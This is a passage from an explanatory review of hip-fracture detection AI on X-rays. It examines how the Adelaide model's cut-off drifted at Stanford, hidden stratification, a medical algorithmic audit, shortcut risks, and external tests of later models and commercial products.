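Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also recalculated the result with "likely fracture" as a positive answer. They call this a simulated forced choice because the radiologists weren't actually made to decide. The radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (0.958 to 1.000), which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap with the model, and the interval now includes the model's 0.994. They caution that this calculation doesn't reflect clinical practice, but the main calculation doesn't either, since a doctor who asks for further imaging has not sent the patient home.

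The radiologists might also have done better with the patients' notes. Gale and colleagues estimated that the hospital's own radiologists, who often had more information than the frontal film, found 97% of fractures, compared with 95.5% for the model in the reader study. The two figures come from different sets of films, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the model would outperform a radiologist in everyday practice. The reader study better supports the narrower claim that the model reads a single frontal film at least as well as a specialist does.

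### Eighty-one films from Stanford

The model's cut-off was 0.62. According to Oakden-Rayner, the team took the highest sensitivity of any reader, about 95%, and found the score that gave the model the same sensitivity on its development data. On the full set of 4,577 Adelaide images, the cut-off gave a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 99.1%.

The Stanford films came from a collection of 93,455 leg X-rays taken between 2003 and 2014. The researchers randomly picked 46 hips with a fracture and 100 without, then excluded hips that contained metal and images with identifying text. This removed 59 of the hips without a fracture but only six of those with one, leaving 41 without and 40 with. Later scans, or films showing a surgical repair, confirmed the fractures, and a radiologist checked that the other hips were intact. The model was not retrained or adjusted for these films.

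The model's AUC at Stanford was 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000), not significantly different from the Adelaide result (p = 0.20). But at the cut-off of 0.62 it flagged only 30 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75.0%, and none of the 41 intact hips, a specificity of 100%. The team had to lower the cut-off to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. This gave a sensitivity of 97.4% (about 39 of the 40 fractures) and a specificity of 87.8% (36 of the 41 intact hips).

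With only 40 fractures in the sample, detecting 30 is compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 60% to 86%. Even 86% is below the bottom of the interval for the Adelaide reader study (91.8%), so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The results at the new cut-off are less certain. The specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, and the team chose the cut-off of 0.0001 after seeing the scores of the same 81 films, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new films.

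To see what these percentages would mean in practice, suppose that 1,000 emergency patients each have one hip X-rayed and that 140 of the hips are broken. This is roughly the rate in Adelaide. (The paper counts 640 broken hips in its validation set but only 356 patients with a fracture, which is hard to reconcile, but both work out at about 14%.)

| Results applied | Cut-off | Missed fractures | False alarms |
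|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide reader study | 0.62 | 6 | 4 |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford | 0.0001 | 4 | 105 |

With the old cut-off, the hospital would miss 35 fractures and see no false alarms, so staff might well think the model was unusually reliable. With the new one, only 57% of the model's flags would be right, compared with 97% in Adelaide. A hospital might still accept 105 false alarms to find 31 more fractures, because a missed fracture can do so much harm. But the estimate is based on so few films that the true number of false alarms could be as low as 45 or as high as 220. The number would also roughly double if the model checked both hips of every patient.

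### Why the AUC gave no warning

At Stanford, 36 of the 41 intact hips scored below 0.0001, while about nine of the ten missed fractures scored between 0.0001 and 0.62. AUC measures only whether broken hips score higher than intact ones. A broken hip with a score of 0.01 was still well above most of the intact hips, but the model did not flag it.

The two cut-offs are also closer than they look. A network of this kind typically adds up the evidence for and against a fracture, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Totals of −5, 0 and 5 become scores of 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. A score of 0.62 corresponds to a total of about 0.5, and a score of 0.0001 to about −9.2.

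Suppose that in Adelaide a faint fracture has a total of 3 and a typical intact hip has a total of −12. At another hospital, something about the images lowers every total by 5. The fracture's total drops to −2, so its score falls from 0.95 to 0.12 and the model misses it. The intact hip's total drops to −17. The AUC doesn't change, because the totals are still in the same order.

In the accepted manuscript, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that they "do not have a reasonable explanation" for the Stanford result. They had expected that a model that kept its AUC would also keep fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. In the published paper, they leave this out and describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind in medical AI.

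The same problem has since appeared in mammography. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a breast cancer detector and set its cut-off on mammograms from one maker's scanners, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal. On mammograms from three other makers, the AUC remained similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not hold. On the worst affected scanner, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.30, where 1 is no better than guessing, and correcting the scores raised the sum to 1.65. In a simulation, a software update that sharpened one scanner's images was enough to upset the balance.

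### What might have lowered the scores

A change of equipment is therefore a plausible cause at Stanford, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no record of Adelaide's scanners and so could not test this. Image processing may also have contributed. The Adelaide images were cropped from films of the whole pelvis, whereas the Stanford images appear to come from films of a single hip, which a technician would centre and expose differently.

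The Stanford fractures may also have been harder to see. The paper does not describe how far they had shifted out of place, and if many were faint cracks, their scores would have been lower on any machine. The location of the fractures doesn't explain the result, because 55% of the Stanford fractures were in the trochanteric region, as were 111 of the 200 in the Adelaide reader study. The high proportion of fractures in the Stanford set doesn't explain it either, because sensitivity is calculated from the fractures alone and half of the hips in the reader study were also broken.

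Selection could matter in other ways, but the paper does not report which departments ordered the Stanford films. If the model learned in Adelaide to treat the look of an emergency film as a sign of fracture, that cue would help less in a hospital where emergency films look different. No one has tested this idea, and the high AUC at Stanford means that the model could not have relied mainly on such a cue.

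The team does not report what specificity a cut-off of 0.0001 would give in Adelaide, which would help narrow the possibilities. If it were about 88%, as at Stanford, intact hips would have scored much the same at both hospitals, and the problem would lie with the fractures. If it were far lower, intact hips must have scored lower at Stanford too, which would point to the equipment or the processing.

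### What a new cut-off requires

A hospital can lower the cut-off without retraining the model, but it needs local films with reliable labels to choose the new value. To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within about three percentage points, it would need around 200 fractures, five times as many as the Stanford test had. At the Adelaide fracture rate, that means X-rays from more than 1,400 emergency patients, with enough follow-up to find the fractures that the first film missed.

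The hospital should also choose the cut-off on one group of patients and check it on another. *TRUST* (2026), a breast cancer screening study, did this when it applied an existing model to a new dataset. It left the model unchanged, set the cut-off on 20% of the new data and measured the results on the other 80%.

A large sample can still mislead if it doesn't resemble the patients and machines the model will be used on. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately set the cut-offs of three AI systems using data that didn't match the target population. When they used images from Philips machines to set the cut-off for GE machines, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. When they used GE images to set the cut-off for Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442%. A cut-off based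 on younger women with cancer and older women without it at least roughly doubled false positives. A hospital that X-rays hips on two makes of machine might therefore need a separate cut-off for each.

Even a cut-off based on a hospital's own films can go out of date, as Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect care. The trial began in late 2023, but they had set the system's cut-offs on images from around 2016. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But in about the first two weeks, the system would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

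The team raised the cut-offs because it wanted the system's callback rate to stay within two percentage points of the human readers' rate. The system's callback rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. This met the target at the first service but not at the second, where the gap was 5.3 points. Kelly and colleagues suspect the causes were newer machines, a different mix of patients and a change in the human readers' habits. In their older data, a newer scanner model already had a callback rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor from the same manufacturer.

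They noticed the problem quickly because the system was flagging too many women, and a hospital can count flags without waiting for a diagnosis. The Stanford problem would be harder to spot. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model would flag 105 hips instead of about 138, and a hospital could easily assume it had fewer fractures than Adelaide. To detect the problem, staff would need to look for fractures among the patients the model had not flagged.

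Roschewitz and colleagues propose correcting the scores without labels. Their method stretches or compresses the scores at the new site until their spread matches that at the original site. About 250 local patients were enough in their mammography tests. But scores can also differ between sites because the patients differ. In their tests, the share of images with cancer was similar on all scanners, between 1.8% and 2.5%. If a hospital had twice as many fractures as Adelaide, matching its scores to Adelaide's would push some real fractures below the cut-off.

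Sometimes no cut-off will help. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports tests of models that detect lesions on head CT slices. In one set of tests, all 242 slices with a lesion scored below 0.5, so the standard cut-off missed every one. Much lower cut-offs, chosen on separate data, found all the lesions but also flagged about 99% of the slices without one. In contrast, the Adelaide model kept a specificity of 87.8% at Stanford after a similar correction, so its scores still contained most of the information a hospital would need.

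Hospitals also need permission and access to change a cut-off. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes recalibration as rarely possible when a model moves between institutions. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products without recalibrating them, because scores and adjustable cut-offs were not available for both. Awais and Rehman (2026) argue in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it. Whether a hospital may then adjust the cut-off depends on the product and the hospital's rules. Retraining the model will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review.

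## Subgroup analysis and the algorithmic audit

The Adelaide model missed a quarter of the fractures at Stanford, but its developers did not report which kinds it missed. Hip fractures range from badly displaced breaks that almost anyone can see to faint cracks that even a specialist can miss. Because displaced breaks are much more common, a model could find all of them, miss most of the faint cracks and still have an excellent overall score.

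### Fractures that the average conceals

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when one label covers several visually different groups of cases that aren't labelled separately, and a good overall score hides poor performance on one of them.

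To look for it in the Adelaide model, a radiologist drew up a list of fracture types and labelled 643 fractures by where the bone had broken and how far the pieces had moved apart. The researchers call this schema completion. It needs extra labels only on the test films, so nobody has to relabel tens of thousands of training images. The model stays the same, and the researchers calculate its sensitivity separately for each type:

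| Type of fracture | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 98.1% |
| Subcapital (just under the ball of the joint) | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Pertrochanteric (through the trochanteric region) | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subtrochanteric (just below that region) | 29 | 95.7% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
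| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |

Sensitivity was significantly lower for subtle and cervical fractures than overall (p < 0.01). The model missed about four of 38 subtle fractures and seven of 81 cervical ones, although the published percentages don't exactly match whole numbers of fractures. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96% for subtle fractures and from 83% to 96% for cervical ones. Both ranges lie below the overall 98.1%, so the weakness is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

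Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the roughly 12 fractures that the model missed. Subtle fractures, for which a doctor most needs help, were so rare that the model could have missed all 38, found every other fracture and still had an overall sensitivity of 94%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on these groups because subtle fractures have faint visual signs and cervical fractures are uncommon. Rarity alone can't explain the cervical result, because subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer and the model found a larger share of them. The two groups may also overlap, since the radiologist classified each fracture by both location and displacement. If many cervical fractures were also subtle, the two low results in the table may reflect the same weakness.

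A 2025 mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, shows how to separate such effects. The researchers found that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after they accounted for breast density, race and age. The published hip results include no similar analysis.

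Schema completion is also limited because it tests only the groups somebody thought to list. The hip fracture list described the break but not the condition of the surrounding bone. In the 2022 audit, the most striking errors involved bones that were abnormal for other reasons.

### Ranking what could go wrong

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding the worst mistakes a medical AI system could make, using the Adelaide model as an example. The procedure is adapted from a method for checking whether an organisation's AI systems follow its own principles. The radiologist who carried out the audit had helped develop the model and so had unusually good access, but an outsider might have questioned choices that a developer took for granted.

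The audit begins with scoping, which means writing down what the system is for and what it should improve. The Adelaide model's task is to detect hip fractures in emergency patients. If it found one, staff would admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. The intended benefits were faster admission and surgery, less work for the emergency department, fewer unnecessary scans and, eventually, better patient health.

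In the next step, mapping, the auditor identifies the people and data the audit needs, then traces how the system works and fits into a patient's care. In Adelaide, three other networks select, crop and filter each image before the fracture network receives it, and a mistake by any of them could cause an error. The auditor also considers how a wrong answer might affect a patient and whether existing safeguards would catch it.

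The auditor then lists the possible failures and ranks them using an engineering technique called failure modes and effects analysis. Each failure gets a risk priority number based on scores for severity and occurrence. In the hip audit, both scores ran from 1 to 4. A severity score of 1 meant the patient was unharmed and needed no intervention, while 4 meant possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. An occurrence score of 1 meant at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day.

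In an invented example of the ranking, the model misses a fracture, a doctor sends the patient home, and the bone shifts. An auditor might score this 4 for severity and 2 for occurrence. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary CT scan might score 2 for severity and 3 for occurrence. Multiplying the scores, as engineers usually do, gives 8 for the missed fracture and 6 for the false alarm, so the missed fracture gets attention first.

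Numbers like these are crude, because a trivial fault that occurs several times a day (1 × 4) scores the same as a fatal one that occurs at most twice a year (4 × 1). Liu and colleagues warn that the number does not measure safety and should not be used to set a threshold for acceptable risk. They use it only to decide which problems to examine first and to provide a baseline for later audits.

The full method has a third score for how likely staff are to notice a failure before it does harm. The auditor left this out because staff following the existing workflow could not easily detect most of the risks, so nearly all of them would have scored the same. Leaving it out makes the ranking simpler, but because the risks are hard to detect, a hospital could not count on its usual routines to catch the model's mistakes.

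Before testing, the auditor collects materials such as descriptions of the data, the results of earlier tests and, if possible, the model itself. The hip auditor had all of these, along with heatmaps for the test images. Liu and colleagues give the training images low priority, because a deep network can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on new patients. An outside auditor can rarely inspect a commercial model's code, but Liu and colleagues think running the model on new cases provides most of the same benefit.

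### Ten errors in 400 hips

The auditor tested the model on the 400 hip images from the reader study, starting with groups of patients. The model's AUC was 0.996 for men and 0.994 for women. It was lowest, at 0.988, for patients over 80, but the radiologists' AUC also fell in that group, to 0.967 from 0.998 for patients aged 61 to 80.

The auditor then compared fracture types and found that the model's AUC was lowest for subtle (0.964), subtrochanteric (0.970) and cervical (0.984) fractures, the same three types on which its sensitivity was lowest in 2019. This is weak confirmation, because both sets of fractures came from the same hospital's archive and probably overlapped. Subtle fractures were also the only type on which the radiologists did better than the model, with an AUC of 0.982, but the test set contained only nine.

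The radiologists' AUC was lower for severely displaced fractures (0.946) than for subtle ones, which looks odd because subtle fractures are much harder to see. A curve fitted to the results of only five readers is probably unreliable for small groups of films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reasonably conclude that the planned subgroups revealed no obviously abnormal behaviour, but a test with nine subtle fractures could easily miss a serious weakness.

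The more surprising results came from exploratory error analysis, in which a radiologist reviews every error and looks for what they have in common. The model made ten errors: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Hips with abnormal bones or joints seemed too common among them, so the auditor went back through all 400 images and labelled every such hip.

The subgroup included six hips. Some had the disordered internal texture of Paget's disease, in which bone breaks down and regrows too quickly, leaving it thick and misshapen. In others, the ball of the joint was severely deformed. The model missed two of the three fractures and wrongly flagged a fracture in one of the three intact hips, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% for the whole set. Liu and colleagues present the two missed fractures as examples of a model missing "an extremely obvious fracture".

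Another missed fracture was badly displaced, although the bone was otherwise unremarkable. The remaining six errors were missed fractures that formed no obvious group.

### Shenton's line and the missed break

To investigate the displaced fracture, the auditor looked at the model's heatmaps, also called saliency maps. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which takes the coarse grids of responses from a late layer of the network, weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score, and adds them together.

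The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that runs along the underside of the neck and the lower edge of the pubic bone. The curve is unbroken in a healthy hip. A step or kink in it can indicate a fracture, so radiologists check it routinely.

The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge of the neck, even when the cortex there was clearly broken and the model had correctly detected the fracture. In the fracture the model missed, the outer cortex was plainly disrupted, but the displaced pieces formed a plausible curve on the inner side. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the model may have mistaken this "pseudo-Shenton's line" for the real one and treated the hip as intact. They add that little can be determined from a single error.

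The subgroup results give a reason to doubt that the model treated the hip as fully intact. Its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the team compared each type with all 200 intact hips, as it presumably did, then even allowing for rounding, each fracture in these groups scored lower than at most seven intact hips. The missed fracture almost certainly belonged to one of these groups, so it scored below the cut-off of 0.62 but above at least 193 of the intact hips. Something in the image had therefore raised its score. A lower cut-off would have caught it but added a few false alarms. The false curve could still explain why it scored so much lower than other displaced fractures.

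The saliency maps are also weaker evidence than they look. Heatmaps blur the location of a signal, so a bright patch on the inner edge may partly reflect the outer one, and a dark patch doesn't prove that the model ignored that region. A paper in Oakden-Rayner's thesis argues that such maps can't justify an individual prediction but are useful when the same pattern appears across many images. By that standard, the repeated neglect of the outer cortex is more convincing than the map of the missed fracture. But the published paper describes the pattern's frequency only as "often" or "almost never" and gives no count.

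Altering the images would be a better test. A researcher could erase the outer cortex from films of fractured hips and see whether the model's scores changed, then do the same with the inner cortex. If only erasing the inner cortex changed the scores, the explanation based on Shenton's line would be much more credible. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, which they call adversarial testing. They cite a study of a COVID-19 model for chest X-rays whose output changed with the side markers on the film and the position of the patient's shoulders. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe no such experiment for the hip model.

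A break in Shenton's line is a real sign of fracture, so relying on it would not be a shortcut in the way that relying on the scanner is. The problem would be that the model used too few of the real signs. Nobody has traced any of these errors to metadata.

### Whether three errors are enough

Three errors in six cases are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from 19% to 81%, and even 19% is far above 2.5%. If ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, three or more would have landed in a particular group of six only about once in 4,600 tries.

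That calculation exaggerates the evidence, because the auditor chose the group after seeing the errors. A radiologist who looks long enough will find something that any ten films have in common, such as arthritis, a rotated leg or a poor exposure. The error rate also depends on how the group is defined. If a looser definition of "abnormal" had added six more hips, all of which the model classified correctly, the error rate would have been 25%.

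Paget's disease can make an X-ray hard for people to read, so the radiologists may also have struggled with the same six hips, but the published comparison of the model with the radiologists doesn't include this group. If the radiologists did struggle, the problem would be less specific to the model, but just as dangerous for the patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that a reader could reasonably consider such findings statistically unreliable. They reply that this doesn't matter, because an audit is meant to discover possible sources of harm, not to show a statistically robust effect. The reply is reasonable, since a hospital that learns of three errors in six Paget's or deformed hips has reason to check more of them, and waiting for a large sample before reporting anything would be reckless. But the paper's summary lists "an increased error rate on cases with abnormal bones" among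 the barriers to safe use, which sounds more like an established finding than a lead to investigate.

Liu and colleagues say that researchers should confirm possible error patterns in a large enough sample. The Adelaide team already had one in its full set of 4,577 validation images. If abnormal hips were as common there as in the reader study, the full set would contain about 70. The actual number was probably somewhat lower, because patients in the full set were about ten years younger on average. An error rate of 50% in 70 abnormal hips would have a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 31 for the six in the reader study.

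*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals. The main subgroup tables for the hip audit give only AUCs, without intervals. That is not enough, because the model missed a displaced fracture at the chosen cut-off despite perfect AUCs for moderately and severely displaced fractures.

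The manuscript in Oakden-Rayner's thesis calls the model more "brittle" than a human, while the published version describes it as prone to unexpected mistakes on cases that people would find simple. The model still missed fewer fractures than any doctor in the reader study. The danger is that a doctor who knows its excellent record may not think to check it on an obvious break.

### Gaps in the audit and possible remedies

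Without scanner records, the audit could not compare the model's performance on different machines. Liu and colleagues list the scanner among the variables an auditor may need to examine, and the Mount Sinai results support checking it. A model could miss more fractures on films from one machine, and an auditor might not be able to tell from the overall figures.

The team also had no data on race or ethnicity. The test at Stanford doesn't fill this gap, because a hospital's overall result can hide differences between groups of patients. The audit excluded hips with metal implants. The metal filter had removed 27% of the hips in the Adelaide archive, so a hospital would need another way to check many of its patients.

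For deformed hips, the auditor recommended further monitoring for false alarms. If monitoring confirmed the problem, the hospital could stop using the model on these patients. The focus on false alarms is odd, because two of the three errors on abnormal hips were missed fractures, which usually do more harm.

Excluding deformed hips would prevent both kinds of error, but only if somebody recognised the deformity before the model ran. A technician might spot it, or the developers could train another filter like the one for metal. Every exclusion also leaves more patients without any benefit the model offers. Liu and colleagues warn that this can create a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care.

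The developers could instead retrain the model with more examples of abnormal hips. If they could not find enough, they could give the existing examples more weight or create artificial ones. A hospital could have a doctor check every result, or set a minimum level of performance in advance and withdraw the model if it fell below that. For missed fractures, this minimum works only if the hospital also follows up the patients the model cleared.

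### Finding groups without labels

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subgroup separately and notes that this requires metadata identifying them. Adelaide's archive lacked some of the most important metadata. Li and colleagues' 2026 method for estimating missing metadata from images could help, but someone still has to choose which traits to estimate and find some images for which those traits are known.

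Clustering avoids both requirements. In their 2019 study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the numbers a network computes just before its final output and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort images with the same diagnosis into two to five groups with similar numbers. They then looked for pairs of groups with very different error rates, which a radiologist could examine to work out what set them apart.

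They tried this on the network that relied on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung. A radiologist had first noticed that reliance while reviewing the network's errors. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group and 17% in the high-error group, so the algorithm had largely found the same pattern without using labels for drains.

Clustering did much worse on a collection of limb X-rays. The model's AUC there was 0.98 for images with metal hardware but 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, yet the clusters barely separated either kind of image. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, while joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively.

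Clustering would not have found the Paget's problem because the researchers considered only clusters of more than 100 images, and the reader study had six abnormal hips. If the clusters were much smaller, some would have high error rates by chance, and a radiologist would have to sort through them all. For a group this rare, reading the model's ten errors was quicker and more likely to work.

Scanners are a more promising target, because each machine takes many films and can change the look of the whole image. When Liu and colleagues reduced brain MRI scans from four sites to two numbers each, the biggest differences were between sites, until they standardised the images. The Mount Sinai hip films also clustered by scanner. The Adelaide team could cluster its own films without knowing which scanner took each one, then compare the model's sensitivity at 0.62 in each cluster. It would have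 to form the clusters from films of intact hips and then assign the fractured ones to them, so that the fractures did not shape the clusters.

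## Tests of later hip fracture models and products

Several teams have since tested hip models on films from more than one hospital. Such tests can reveal a loss of sensitivity like the Adelaide model's at Stanford, but they are less likely to reveal a shortcut like the Mount Sinai model's, because finding one usually requires comparing patients with similar metadata. Teams that broke down their results mostly did so by fracture type, image type or bone condition, not by scanner or department.

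### Models tested at more than one hospital

OccuNet is a model from Wenzhou, China, for detecting femoral neck fractures. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, Nai-Feng Tian and colleagues published their results in September 2026. They used data from 2,576 patients at four hospitals, training the model on 810 and testing it on another 760 from the same source and 1,006 in three external sets. Across all test patients, its AUC was 0.99, its sensitivity 97.5% and its specificity 98.8%.

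These figures combine internal and external patients, so OccuNet could have performed worse at the other hospitals than they suggest, though its drop was probably not as large as the Adelaide model's. If the fractures were spread evenly and OccuNet found every one in the internal set, its sensitivity on the external sets would be nearly 96%. Sensitivity on a single external set could be lower, at about 87% if that set held a third of the external patients and the model missed no fractures elsewhere.

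Every patient in the OccuNet study had a CT or MRI scan soon after the X-ray, which made the labels reliable. Scanning everyone also removed a shortcut that was possible in Na and Ahn's knee study, where CT scans were far more common among patients with fractures than among those without. In the OccuNet study, doctors had been worried enough to order a scan for the patients without fractures too. But the study left out everyone whose doctors were satisfied with the X-ray, so the specificity may be different in ordinary emergency patients.

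For 189 fractures, the original X-ray was negative or unclear. OccuNet found 94.7% of these, compared with 86.2% for radiologists and 68.8% for emergency doctors. A model that finds fractures people miss might be detecting faint signs in the bone or picking up patient characteristics associated with fractures. The radiologists' result suggests that most of these X-rays contained visible signs of fracture. Matching patients with and without fractures on age, sex and scanner would test more directly whether OccuNet relied on those signs.

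Tian and colleagues also trained OccuNet on films with simulated cable shadows, motion blur and overexposure. This should make the model less sensitive to differences in how a film was taken, but doesn't prevent it from recognising which X-ray machine took the film.

*Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop between hospitals. All 806 patients had a femoral neck fracture, and the model had to locate the fracture and sort it into one of the four Garden types (I and II are undisplaced, III and IV displaced). The mean AUC fell from 0.96 on patients from the two hospitals that supplied the training data to 0.75 on patients from two other hospitals. The real drop may be smaller, because the AUCs in the paper's table for the internal test patients average 0.90.

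Han and colleagues list differences in equipment and settings at the external hospitals among the study's limitations. They evidently had some information about equipment, since they checked that artificially expanding the training set had not changed its mix of manufacturers. But they split the external results only by type of image. Accuracy was 85% on CT and 75% on X-rays.

The data also contain an obvious potential shortcut. Across all four hospitals, 84% of the X-ray images showed a displaced fracture, compared with 61% of the CT images. A network can easily distinguish an X-ray from a CT slice, so it could learn to predict types III and IV more often for X-rays. Nobody has tested whether this model did. If so, its accuracy would fall at any hospital that used the two kinds of scan differently.

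Yilmaz, Gem and colleagues (2025), in *An automated hip fracture detection, classification system on pelvic radiographs*, pooled 1,657 films from three Turkish hospitals, then set 326 aside for testing. Their best model was 98% accurate on films from these hospitals, compared with 85% for 35 clinicians. The test doesn't show how the model would do at a fourth hospital, although they say that using three makes the study more reliable.

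Fractures made up 25% of the films at one of these hospitals and about 12% at the other two. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.60 in both the training and test sets. That is far below the best model's 0.995, so the hospital can't have been its main source of information. Age is a more serious concern, because about 40% of the films were of people under 40, who rarely break a hip.

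The 2025 model from *Deep learning based screening model for hip diseases on plain radiographs* kept almost all of its accuracy at a second Korean hospital. But its task was to distinguish severe hip disease from a normal hip, and only 76 of the 1,226 diseased hips had a fracture. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model detects fractures.

| Model | Training data | Films from other hospitals | AUC | Other results | Results split by |
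|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccuNet | 810 patients | 1,006 patients in three sets | 0.99, internal and external combined | sensitivity 97.5%, specificity 98.8%, combined | whether the first X-ray was clear |
| Han and colleagues | 423 patients, two hospitals | 277 patients, two hospitals | 0.96, then 0.75 elsewhere | accuracy 79% elsewhere | X-ray or CT |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | films from three hospitals | none | 0.995 at the same hospitals | accuracy 98% | fracture, implant or neither |
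| Hip disease screening model | 1,103 films, one hospital | 400 films, one hospital | 0.99, then 0.98 elsewhere | sensitivity 96%, then 93%; specificity 97%, then 96% | version of the model |

The screening model's sensitivity and specificity at the second hospital are hard to interpret. Its developers used the Youden index to choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. They don't say whether they kept that cut-off at the second hospital or calculated a new one. If they calculated a new one, the test could not have revealed a problem like the one at Stanford.

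A model can also fail at a new hospital before it checks for a fracture, because cropping the X-ray in the wrong place can cut the fracture out. *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm* describes a system that first locates the hip, as the Adelaide system does. For 100 patients in an external dataset, it located the hip almost perfectly in frontal views, but in side views the share of hips it located fell from 98.5% to 84%.

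### When two hospitals share a shortcut

A high AUC at a second hospital is good evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts specific to the first. A model that depended mainly on one hospital's marker letters, or on the image texture of a scanner the second hospital doesn't own, should do much worse there, as the pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues trained on the most unbalanced data did in Indiana.

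Some shortcuts work almost everywhere. In most countries, patients with a suspected hip fracture have an urgent X-ray lying down, while those with a routine order may be able to stand. A model could learn to recognise an urgent X-ray from the patient's position, or from a blanket or monitoring wire in the image.

Suppose the imaginary hospital with two X-ray machines marks all its emergency orders urgent and all its clinic orders routine. A model that detects only urgency then has the same AUC there as one that detects only the machine, about 0.72. At a second hospital, with 60 fractures among 500 urgent films and 12 among 1,500 routine films, the urgency model's AUC is 0.80. External validation would make this useless fracture detector look better than it did at the first hospital, because the second hospital marks fewer of its patients without fractures as urgent.

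Testing the model on urgent films alone, or matching patients with and without fractures on order priority, would reveal its reliance on priority at either hospital. A model could rely on the department in the same way if emergency films look similar across hospitals and emergency patients have more fractures.

But order priority alone would rarely produce an AUC as high as 0.98. For a sign that is either present or absent, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. To reach 0.98, the sign would have to appear in, for example, 98% of fracture films and only 2% of the others. At Mount Sinai, a model that used all the hospital process variables reached only 0.89. An external AUC of 0.98 in a test on ordinary patients therefore suggests that the model has learned something about the injury, though it may still use urgency on difficult films.

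That partial reliance could harm patients without lowering the AUC much. An old woman who walks into a clinic with a hairline hip fracture has her X-ray ordered as routine and perhaps taken standing. If the model has learned that such X-rays rarely show fractures, it may give hers a low score. Most test sets would include too few patients like her to affect the overall result.

Much stronger shortcuts can arise when researchers assemble the two groups of patients separately. The hip disease screening study took its diseased hips from patients who had a hip replacement and its normal hips from patients whose radiology reports described no abnormality, and it used the same method at the second hospital. If surgeons at both hospitals ordered standing films before an operation, and other doctors usually did not, the word "stand" on the film would separate the groups at both.

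The first version of that model, whose heatmaps centred on such marks, had an internal AUC of 0.99. The third version, which was trained and tested only on processed images, focused on the sciatic notch, a part of the pelvis behind the hip joint, and had an AUC of 0.97. The team tested only the fourth version at the second hospital. Testing the first version there too would have shown whether external validation could detect its apparent reliance on the marks, since an AUC near 0.99 would have meant that it could not.

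### Commercial products on emergency patients

Tests that include every eligible patient avoid the problem of separately chosen groups. *AI Catches 97 Percent of Emergency Hip Fractures* (Yesil, 2026) describes such a study of SmartUrgences, a product of the French company Milvue. It covered 539 consecutive emergency patients aged 60 and over at two hospitals. Because all of them came from emergency departments, the software could not gain by distinguishing emergency films from clinic films. The age limit also made age a weaker clue.

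SmartUrgences gave a definite answer for 487 patients, 191 of whom had a fracture. Its sensitivity was 97.4% and its specificity was 86.5%, which works out to 5 missed fractures and 40 false alarms. The main analysis left out the other 52 patients, whose films the software had marked as doubtful, though a doctor would have to follow them up too. If doubtful results count as positive, sensitivity is at least as high, but specificity could be as low as 74%, depending on how many of the 52 had a fracture.

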